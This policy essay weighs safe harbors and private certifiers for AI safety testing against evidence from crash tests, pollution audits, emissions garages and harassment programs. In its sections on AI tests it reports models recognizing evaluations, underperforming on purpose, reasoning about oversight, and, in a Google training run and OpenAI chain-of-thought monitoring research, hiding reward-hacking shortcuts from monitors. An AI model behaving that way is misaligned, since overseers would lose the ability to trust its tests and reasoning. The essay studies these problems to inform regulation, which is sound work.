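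The effect on the climate target is considerable. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission vehicles, fell by 16 percent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that the same cars' emissions on the road fell by only 1 percent. Growing sales of plug-in hybrids probably explain part of the difference, but manufacturers could also improve their official averages by selling more of them.

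None of these tests gave manufacturers immunity from lawsuits. An IIHS rating helps a manufacturer sell cars, while the European test is a condition of selling them and determines whether the manufacturer meets its emissions target. The evidence therefore cannot show how much immunity would change a company's behavior. It supports a more limited prediction that AI companies will work hardest on the test results they need, and that those results may improve much faster than safety as a whole.

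The RAV4 also complicates the case against safe harbors, because the risk of a lawsuit from an injured passenger had not led Toyota to make the passenger side as strong as the driver's. Liability does not reliably correct a narrow test. Still, the passenger could argue in court that a reasonable manufacturer would have strengthened both sides. If a good driver-side rating had given Toyota immunity, the passenger could not have made that claim, and Toyota would have had one less legal reason to examine the untested side.

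### Why AI tests are a harder case

A safe harbor needs a requirement that a developer can plan for and a court can check. This is one reason to have certifiers propose measurable targets, as Ohio's HB 628 does. AI safety is difficult to turn into such targets, partly because a model's test result depends on how hard the testers try. In a crash test, IIHS sets the speed and the position of the barrier. But testers looking for a dangerous capability have to draw it out of the model, which specialists call elicitation. This may take better instructions, suitable tools, or more attempts.

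Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a network each time it tries. A tester who lets it try once will probably report that it cannot break in. If the attempts are independent, a tester who allows 100 has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A criminal may well be able to make 100 attempts.

A developer wants a low score on such a test, so it has a reason not to pay for thorough elicitation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. A law that required only "a cybersecurity evaluation" would let the developer or its certifier decide how much effort to put into elicitation. Two developers with equally dangerous models could then report different results without either lying.

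AI tests can also go out of date quickly. When IIHS introduced its corner test in 2012, about 10 percent of the vehicles tested earned a good rating, and by 2023 virtually all did. The test remained useful for years because the laws of physics did not change and cars changed slowly. AI models may come to solve every task in a test, and the scores then no longer distinguish one model from another. A model may also have an ability that nobody has thought to test.

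*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. This safeguard is less reliable if a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved very good at this, better than any model current in October 2026, when Cheng wrote. The benchmark that measures this ability did not exist when Google released the model, so outsiders did not know about the ability, and a list of tests drawn up then could not have included that benchmark.

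A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015, US regulators announced that the company had installed software that detected official emissions tests and reduced the cars' output of nitrogen oxides during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn during training to treat tests differently without anyone at the AI company intending it.

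OpenAI has observed an increase in "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario it was given. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful by itself, and a model that reasons about oversight does not necessarily behave worse without it. But a model would need such reasoning to get around its monitors, and OpenAI warns that the reasoning may not stay visible as training continues.

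Developers check whether models recognize tests or deliberately underperform on them. Google's report has a section on both in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a legislature publishes a detailed list of tests, developers can more easily know what will satisfy the law, but models may also recognize the tests more easily. Keeping some tests secret would reduce that risk, but developers would then have less of the certainty that a safe harbor promises.

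### Google's training accident

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a safety measure improved while the behavior it was supposed to track got worse. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that lets it score well without doing the task properly. Google penalized such shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

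According to Google's safety report, which Cheng quotes, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common during the run. If those signs fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning made the model less likely to mention shortcuts.

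Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the training was working. If a safe harbor had required developers to show that their models rarely wrote about shortcuts, this model would have come closer to meeting that requirement as its shortcuts became harder to detect.

This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. The pressure also acted on a model during training, whereas a law would act on a company. Google found the problem because it checked the solutions as well as the reasoning, and it gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. A developer whose legal protection depended on such a measure would have a strong reason to train its models to do well on it.

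OpenAI researchers had already studied this kind of pressure deliberately in *CoT Monitoring*. They used one AI model to read another's reasoning and report signs of cheating, then made those reports part of the second model's training reward. A little of this training made models more capable and better aligned with what their developers wanted, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. A measure that is useful when little depends on it can therefore become misleading when a great deal does, as would be the case if complete immunity depended on the required tests.

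### What an imperfect test still catches

Defenders of required tests can reply that even a narrow test saves lives, and a study of crash ratings supports them. IIHS studied frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 and found that drivers of vehicles rated good in the corner test were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. An acceptable rating was associated with an 11 percent lower risk, and a marginal rating with 5 percent. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for driver characteristics. They could not identify corner crashes in the data, so the benefit in those crashes is probably larger.

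The results for side crashes, which have a separate test, are even stronger. Only about 1 in 5 vehicles earned a good rating at first, but 99 percent eventually did. IIHS reports that drivers of vehicles with a good rating were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor one.

Manufacturers also dealt with the weak passenger side once IIHS began to rate it, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested was rated good on both sides. The same problem then appeared in the back seat. InsuranceNewsNet's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* describes a new version of the 40 percent test with additional measurements. All 15 vehicles in the first group had a good rating in the original test, but most did not adequately protect a rear passenger's head and neck. Manufacturers improved the parts of the car that each test measured,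 and IIHS had to keep looking for weaknesses its tests had missed.

Required tests could similarly improve AI models in the areas they cover. A developer that has never checked whether its model would help with a cyberattack will learn something even from a weekend of red-teaming. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but the Google run is a reason to check separately whether cheating has also declined in situations the tests do not cover.

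An imperfect test is also more trustworthy when a model fails it than when it passes. If testers get a model to break into a network, they have shown that it can, but if they do not succeed, a more patient attacker still might. The test can therefore catch an obviously dangerous model that a careless developer is about to release, even if it misses subtler dangers. This is a good argument for making tests compulsory and for refusing legal protection to developers whose models fail.

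It is a much weaker argument for immunity after a pass. A model may pass because the elicitation was halfhearted, the list was outdated, or the model recognized the test.

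## Choosing a lenient certifier

A test result depends on how hard the testers try, so a developer that needs a certificate has reason to care who does the testing. A certifier that allows a weekend of red-teaming may honestly report what it found, but it is much more likely to pass a dangerous model than a certifier that allows three months.

### How standards can fall without fraud

The developer usually chooses and pays the certifier, so it can act on this difference. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects its model to have a 60 percent chance of passing with the strict certifier and a 95 percent chance with the lenient one, and that both charge the same fee. If a certificate brings in $1 million of extra sales, choosing the lenient certifier is worth $350,000 to the developer. If a safe harbor means the certificate also saves $8 million in expected damages, the choice is worth $3.15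 million.

Some customers may trust the strict certifier more, and their extra business might well make up for $350,000, but it is much less likely to make up for $3.15 million. A court would give both certificates the same effect. A safe harbor therefore strengthens the motive to shop for a lenient certifier, even if it does not change the tests.

The strict certifier now loses clients. It can accept that and shrink, or shorten its tests to win them back. Nobody has to take a bribe or falsify a result. Some certifiers may sincerely believe that a weekend of testing is enough, and they will end up with most of the business. The average standard would then fall even if no certifier changed its own.

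Certifiers also have reasons to stay strict, such as protecting their reputation and keeping their license. Other industries where companies pay for their own inspections offer some evidence of how strong those reasons are.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment on this system with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

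Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons of the year. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them, despite safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could lose its certification, and the regulator could void its reports for other plants. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

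The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

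The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the colleges secretly checked a sample of them too. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors had also placed 73 percent of the plants just under the limit, where a reading shows compliance without being low enough to raise suspicion. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

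The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less certain than the one about reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

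Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. For readings less than 50 percent over the limit, the figure was below 10 percent. Similarly, stricter certifiers would make AI models safer only if failing a test had consequences, such as a delayed release or the loss of legal protection.

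Gujarat has since adopted parts of the new system permanently. Its regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that someone must double-check the auditors' work.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. Drivers choose which garage to use, and the state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage earns the same fee whether the car passes or fails, but a driver annoyed by a failed test may take future repairs elsewhere, and those repairs are worth far more than the test.

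Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for mileage, age, model and area. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, a new competitor led garages to pass roughly one in every 100 cars they would otherwise have failed. Pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

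Garages in crowded areas might differ from others for reasons unrelated to competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should not matter. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Among ordinary cars, it mainly affected models from 2000 or earlier, which are easier to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, but this also resets some internal checks, leaving them incomplete. The state allowed two incomplete checks on the older models and only one on newer ones.

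This is strong circumstantial evidence, though Bennett and colleagues say it does not prove that competition caused the leniency. Each competitor's effect is also small compared with the total amount of cheating. They cite earlier research from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Limiting the number of certifiers would therefore not solve the problem, since even a garage with no close competitor has customers to please.

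A stricter legal standard may not solve the problem of lenient certifiers either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars that should have been at risk of failing the new limits passed them immediately. If a legislature required more AI tests but left lenient certifiers in place, it might see a similarly sudden and unconvincing improvement.

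AI certifiers could face much more pressure to be lenient than garages do. A garage that fails a driver loses one customer among many, but a certifier with only four large developers as clients could lose a quarter of its income by failing one. A regulator would also find a certifier's leniency harder to prove, because choosing a short test may be within the certifier's rights, whereas a mechanic who erases fault codes is committing fraud.

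### Approved privacy programs for children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is a closer legal parallel to the AI bills. This US law requires websites to get a parent's verified consent before collecting a child's personal information. A website can join a private program approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The program's requirements must be at least as strict as the law's, and members count as complying with the law, according to JD Supra. The programs charge fees to the members they are supposed to monitor.

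TRUSTe, a company that ran one of these programs, also sold privacy seals to websites in general. In 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it promised. In 2017 it settled with New York's attorney general over weak checks for tracking technology on children's websites. In both cases, TRUSTe could have saved money by checking less without lowering its written standards.

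The FTC approved a program run by Aristotle International in 2012. In early 2021, FTC staff warned the company that its monitoring was inadequate and it might lose its approval, according to Millar and Marshall (2021). Aristotle announced on 1 June that it was leaving, and the FTC removed it from the approved list on 4 August. Samuel Levine, who was leading the FTC's consumer protection bureau, criticized the "clear conflict of interest" in how such programs get their money in the agency's announcement of the removal.

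Aristotle was the first program to lose FTC approval in two decades of enforcement, as Bloomberg Law's *Aristotle Loses FTC Approval for Children's Privacy Compliance* (2021) reports. The TRUSTe cases make it more likely that the FTC seldom looked closely than that the other programs did their work well.

In 2025, the FTC revised its rules to require the programs to publish lists of their members and report more to the agency. Journalists and parents can now see which websites a program vouches for, and a program with many bad members should be easier to spot. But the websites still choose and pay the program.

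Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's general seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. If the examination is easy, a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a site that customers already trust. Similarly, the developers most eager for a safe harbor might be those most worried about lawsuits. Edelman's finding is only suggestive here, because TRUSTe's seal gave websites no immunity from lawsuits. If the examination were demanding, the worst applicants would fail it or stay away.

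This evidence shows that a government can let private programs decide who complies with the law and then take years to remove one that neglects its duties. It does not show that websites chose Aristotle because it was lenient, and it does not measure how much poor monitoring harmed children.

### The case for competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the most developed argument that competition among private regulators can raise standards. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and are too slow to change the rules they have. If industry bodies write the standards instead, they argue, private companies decide how to weigh safety and fairness against innovation, a choice that should belong to voters and their representatives.

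Under their solution, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that they can achieve that outcome, and the government later audits them against it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators but can choose which one. The regulators then compete to find cheaper and more effective methods. For example, a regulator that oversees banks might build AI tools to sample each bank's transactions automatically.

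Gujarat's original system had a similar structure but did not effectively audit the auditors. Plants wanted a reading below the limit, and until the experiment nobody systematically compared the readings with the actual pollution. If the government had done so, a reputation for leniency would have been dangerous for an auditor. Hadfield and Clark's proposal also has an advantage over a voluntary safe harbor because companies must buy the service, so the government does not have to offer them legal protection to get them to join.

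The proposal works best for harms that are common enough to measure. A regulator whose clients' cars crash twice as often as others will soon have to explain why. Attacks on power companies are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose a lenient certifier passes ten models, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of causing such an attack because nobody ran the six-week test. If the risks are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that no attack will occur and the certifier will have a perfect record. For rare disasters, the government has to examine the certifier's work, because it cannot wait for the outcome. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every situation.

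### What keeps a private regulator vigilant

A government that licenses private regulators still has to give them a reason to invest in good methods. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways of doing this. In the model, a private regulator first decides whether to pay for good staff and tools. AI companies see its choice and then decide how careful to be. In the cases that matter most, the companies behave safely under a careful regulator and take risks under a careless one.

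The government might try to pay only for results by giving the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. But the regulator would then do better by remaining careless than by investing in good tools. Once it has invested in the tools, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover their cost. Raising the bounty does not solve the problem.

Bova and colleagues recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government always pays the regulator, but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behavior. Let c be the extra cost of careful work, g the government's payment for each company, and p the chance that a careless regulator notices that a company is unsafe. Companies compete in pairs in the model. A careful regulator earns g − c, because the companies behave. A careless one has two unsafe companies and keeps its payment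 only if it catches both, so it expects gp². Careful work is more profitable if

g > c / (1 − p²).

If a careless regulator catches nobody, the payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of doing the job well. If it catches half of the unsafe companies by luck, the payment must be at least a third larger than that cost.

A flat fee that the regulator always keeps does not help, because it raises the income of careful and careless regulators equally, so carelessness remains cheaper.

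The recommended payment only partly solves the problem. In simulations where regulators and companies copied whatever had worked for others, many regulators became careful but some did not. After companies had behaved well for a while, regulators could become complacent, and unsafe behavior then returned. A large payment makes more regulators careful, but it can also slow low-risk innovation. Bova and colleagues consider this slowdown a minor concern if AI could do great harm to outsiders.

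The model also assumes that the government finds out when a regulator has missed something. Suppose a careless certifier with one client never notices anything, and the government discovers its failure with probability q. The certifier now expects to keep g(1 − q), so careful work pays only if

g > c / q.

If the government re-examined one model in five, close to the rate of re-checks in Gujarat, and always found the problem when it looked, the payment would have to be more than five times the cost of careful work, or more than $10 million for the $2 million six-week test. If it re-examined one in twenty, the payment would have to exceed $40 million. Bova and colleagues stress that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies itself.

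Bova and colleagues' model assumes that companies are matched with regulators and cannot pick the most lenient one. In a free market, they expect companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favorably. The model is therefore better evidence for how to reward certifiers that a government assigns than for letting certifiers compete for developers' business.

### Remedies aimed at the certifier

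**Random assignment** prevents certifiers from attracting clients with a reputation for leniency. The older rule in Gujarat made plants change auditors after three years, but a plant could still pick another lenient one. Random assignment is harder for AI than for textile plants because there are only a few leading developers, and a certifier that understands biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks. A new certifier also has to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of work, as in financial accounting. A government could do the same for AI and choose at random only among certifiers with the right expertise.

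**Pooled payment** means that developers pay into a common fund, which pays the certifiers. The certifier no longer needs to please any particular developer, and the fund can set a fee that covers serious testing. Duflo and colleagues doubt that this would work without random assignment, since plants could still shop for a favorable auditor. Higher pay alone would probably do little, because an unmonitored auditor could keep the money or return some of it to the client.

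Re-checks appear to have had an effect of their own in Gujarat, but the evidence is weaker than for the whole package. Duflo and colleagues introduced the main changes together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. When they added accuracy pay in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently re-checked one of those auditors' other clients.

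AI models are easier to re-check than factories in one respect, because pollution changes from day to day, while a developer can store the exact version of the model that the certifier tested. But it is harder to know what a second team should find when it re-tests the model. In Gujarat, an auditor's pollution reading counted as right if it matched the college's. If a government paid AI certifiers for agreeing with a second team, both teams could run the same easy tests and find no problems.

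Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea that could help, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a government laboratory could train a model with a hidden weakness and send it to certifiers as if it were an ordinary product. If a certifier passed it, the government would know that the certifier's methods were inadequate without having to wait for a disaster.

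Certifiers could already **lose their licenses** in Gujarat, in New York and under the children's privacy law. New York used this power most actively. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages. After these audits and complaints from consumers, it revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues still found signs of leniency in the data from that period. A garage may gain more from lenient tests than it expects to lose from being caught.

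Ball relies heavily on this remedy, because a negligent certifier's clients would lose their protection too. Gujarat had a comparable rule on paper that let the regulator void all of a dishonest auditor's reports, but auditors falsified readings anyway. The penalty might worry large AI developers more than it worried small factories, because the developers would have more to lose. But a commission might hesitate to strip several careful developers of protection over their certifier's carelessness with another client. A regulator might be more willing to use a milder penalty, such as a temporary suspension that left existing certificates in force.

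**Certifier liability** would let victims sue a certifier that had carelessly passed a dangerous model. None of these industries provides a test of this remedy, so the case for it is theoretical. Liability would give the certifier its own reason to ask for the six-week test, even if the developer was immune. The main obstacle is that a certifier may own very little compared with the damage an AI system could do. Suppose it has $20 million, and leaving out the test raises the chance of a $3 billion attack by 0.2 percentage points. Since the certifier cannot lose more than it owns, leaving out the test adds only $40,000 to its expected losses, which is small compared with the loss of a major client.

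The certifier would need $1 billion in assets or insurance before its expected loss equaled the $2 million cost of the test. A legislature could require that much insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check how certifiers work. The requirement might also leave few certifiers in business. The suppliers that stopped selling materials for medical implants faced the same combination of small profits and very large potential liability.

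### The payment rules in SB 813 and Anthropic's draft

Under California's new law, SB 813, the developer chooses and pays its certifier. The final text on GovBuddy allows an IVO to charge "reasonable market rates" but bans fees that depend on the result. It also requires the IVO to be independent of the developer's management and control.

Anthropic took the same approach to payment in a draft federal bill, which it circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them any fee not tied to the outcome. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

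A ban on result-based fees prevents the crudest arrangement, in which a developer pays only if it passes. But New York's garages charged the same price for a pass and a fail, and drivers still returned to the lenient ones. An AI certifier paid a fixed fee also wants the developer to return with its next model. In Bova and colleagues' model, a regulator has no reason to improve if its payment does not depend on how well it does its job.

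California's reference to market rates could also keep fees too low for a thorough audit, as the market rate in Gujarat was. If developers prefer short tests, competition could push the market rate for AI audits down to the price of a short test, and a certifier that charged for three months of work might look unreasonable.

SB 813 includes other safeguards. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and must consider conflicts of interest, poor documentation, misrepresentation and failure to follow appropriate standards. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The law does not require random assignment, a common fund or repeat testing by the agency. The agency could add re-checks to the procedures it must write by 2028. Without them, it would have to rely on the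 IVOs' own documents or on complaints to learn about careless testing.

Anthropic's draft would give the government less control over who can be an evaluator. According to Stanciuc, Shakeel Hashim wrote in the publication Transformer that the draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft also differs considerably from the paper by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark, in which the government licenses and audits every private regulator. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft, but the part it named concerns which state laws the bill would override.

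Bullock's prediction fits the evidence from Gujarat and New York, where certifiers were licensed and clients still obtained lenient results. Licensing is therefore only a first step, but it at least lets the government revoke a certifier's license.

The weakness of California's payment rule matters less than it would have under the first version of the bill, because an audit is now only evidence in court. A plaintiff can show the jury, for example, that the certifier spent a weekend on work that takes others three months, and a lenient certificate may then do little to protect the developer. The same rule would be much riskier under a law like Ohio's HB 628, where a victim could prove that the testing was careless and still lose the case.

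## Documenting risk instead of reducing it

Even a strict, independent certifier can miss a danger if it mainly examines a developer's paperwork. Suppose a law rewards developers for having a red-teaming program. One developer commits fraud by reporting that outside specialists completed the six-week test when they never started it. Another runs the test, reports truthfully that the model helped the specialists break into the network, and releases the model unchanged, so the test has made nobody safer. A third has a red-teaming committee, a sign-off form and a two-day exercise that it always schedules too late to delay a release. It describes the program accurately, but the program has no effect on what it sells.

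The developer with the committee is practicing symbolic compliance. Penalties for false statements would deter the fraud but not the committee, because nobody has lied. The committee and its forms give the developer evidence in its favor, while the honest report of a bad result at least gives evidence to an injured person. Many of the people who run such a program may believe it works.

### How a procedure becomes proof of compliance

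The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of how symbolic compliance arises, using US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to work out how to comply. They responded with visible measures, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another until most large companies had them. Judges then began to treat these measures as a sign that an employer did not discriminate. The companies subject to the law had thus largely decided what obeying it meant, which Edelman called legal endogeneity.

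*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) found that such procedures became symbols of compliance inside organizations first and influenced judges later. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges took the existence of a procedure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. This is a correlation, and judges may have looked less closely at procedures when the employee's case was already weak. Even so, it suggests that courts may treat an AI developer's safety documents as evidence of safety without asking whether the measures they describe work.

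An AI law could easily start the same process. Legislators leave the requirements vague because nobody yet knows the best way to test a model, and developers fill the gap with frameworks, committees and reports. Under California's SB 813, an audit is only evidence, but if judges get used to accepting audits without asking what the auditor did, an audit could come to protect developers much as a safe harbor would.

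Edelman's theory allows that some visible procedures can be useful. A company may create a safety committee to impress regulators and then appoint a chair who insists on delaying a release. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on her book, examines when symbolic structures might be effective. Research on workplace harassment offers some evidence about which procedures help.

### Harassment programs as a legal defense

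In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defense against liability for harassment by supervisors, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. The defense applies if the harassment did not lead to a firing, demotion or similar action. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. A complaint procedure helps the employer prove both, and an employee who never used it may lose for that reason.

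The Court required employers to do more than write a policy, and Boca Raton lost because it had never given its policy to its beach lifeguards. But the ruling mostly rewarded companies for what they were already doing. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020) reports that by 1997, 95 percent of American companies had grievance procedures and 75 percent had mandatory training.

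These programs showed little sign of working. In surveys of federal workers, 42 percent of women reported in 1980 that someone had harassed them in the previous two years. By 1987, three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, but the figure was still 42 percent, and in 1994 it was 44 percent. However, training may also teach people to recognize harassment, so reports could stay flat even if harassment fell.

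To get around this problem, Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, measured the share of managers who were women. Women often leave their jobs after harassment, so a program that reduces it should leave a company with more women managers. Dobbin and Kalev surveyed 805 private employers about when they had introduced each program between 1971 and 2002, and matched the answers with the employers' yearly reports to the government on the sex and race of their staff. They then compared this share before and after each program began, adjusting for other personnel policies and for trends in the employer's state and industry. Their 2020 article gives the main results as percentages.

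| Program | What happened to women's share of management jobs |
|---|---|
| Training for all employees on forbidden behavior | White women fell by more than 5 percent; other groups showed no clear change |
| Formal grievance procedure, at companies with the fewest women managers | African American women fell by 14 percent, and Latina and Asian American women by 10 percent; white women showed no clear change |
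| Separate training for managers | White women rose by more than 6 percent, African American and Asian American women by 5 percent, and Latina women by 2 percent |

Grievance procedures can satisfy a company's lawyers and still leave victims worse off. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the procedures' poor results mainly to retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, two-thirds of the women who had reported a harasser were then assaulted, taunted, demoted or fired. Many companies demanded proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than courts use for such claims, and they rarely fired or moved the harasser. Only about one victim in ten made a formal complaint.

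The difference between the two kinds of training is more surprising. Ordinary employee training lists forbidden acts and treats men as suspects, and experiments suggest that the men most inclined to harass become more accepting of harassment afterwards. Manager training asks people to spot trouble among others and step in. Diversity training for managers did not have the same effect as harassment training for managers, and Dobbin and Kalev take this as evidence that the harassment training was not simply a sign of a company that cared about equality. Grievance procedures did no better at companies that also trained managers this way.

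The evidence is limited because companies chose when to adopt a program, and some may have done so because harassment was getting worse. The number of women managers also depends on many things besides harassment. Dobbin and Kalev's article calls the standard programs "managerial snake oil", which is a stronger claim than the data support. Most employers in the study had adopted grievance procedures before 1998, so the data cannot show how the legal defense itself changed their behavior.

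Some alternatives look better. Bystander training, which teaches people to interrupt harassment when they see it, has the most evidence behind it. Four months after a course, US Army trainees were more likely to report having stepped in to stop a sexual assault or stalking. People do at least come forward to ombuds offices, which hear complaints confidentially and outside the chain of command. MIT's office was receiving 500 harassment and related complaints a year by the early 1980s, and more than 90 percent of the people who used it wanted an informal, confidential process.

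A judge who asks only whether a company trains its staff cannot tell training that seems to help from training that seems to backfire. The company then has no legal reason to find out which kind it bought. A court that asked only whether an AI developer had a red-teaming policy would have the same problem.

### Certified companies and data breaches

In data security, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require companies that handle card payments to follow a common standard, and the largest must pass a yearly assessment to be certified. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed payments for merchants, passed in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had been copying card data from its network, in one of the largest such thefts on record. Visa then took Heartland off its list of compliant companies. A Visa executive said investigators had never found a breached company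 to be fully compliant at the time of the breach.

Target, the retail chain, passed its own assessment in September 2013. Within about two months, thieves had begun stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its stores. Target had bought the kind of security software that an assessor would hope to find. The software detected the intrusion and raised alarms, but Target's staff did not act on them in time.

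These two breaches show how little a yearly certificate may reveal about a company's conduct in the months that follow. They do not show that the standard is worthless, because nobody knows how many thefts it prevented. Visa's position was convenient, since investigators who search a large company after a breach will usually find some lapse. But judging compliance afterwards gave companies a reason to stay careful once they were certified, because Visa promised to spare them its own fines only if they were still compliant at the time of the breach.

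Ohio wrote a similar condition into a safe harbor. Its Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses an affirmative defense to certain data breach lawsuits if their cybersecurity programs meet recognized industry standards (Jones Day, 2018). Such a program is optional. To use the defense, a business must have maintained and complied with the program at the time of the breach, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*. Blank Rome's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* adds that the business must prove that it did.

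Ohio's proposed AI bill, HB 628, is more generous to developers than the older law because it puts the burden of proof on the victim. An outsider would struggle to prove that a safety procedure existed only on paper, while the developer has the records and the staff who know what happened. The older law therefore puts the burden on the party that can more easily meet it.

Other states followed Ohio with variations. Iowa allows the defense only if a company spends at least as much on its program as its most recent estimate of its maximum probable loss, Quinn Emanuel notes. A written policy alone cannot meet that condition, although a low estimate of the loss would reduce the required spending. Since September 2025, Nebraska has protected qualifying companies from class actions, Crowell & Moring reports.

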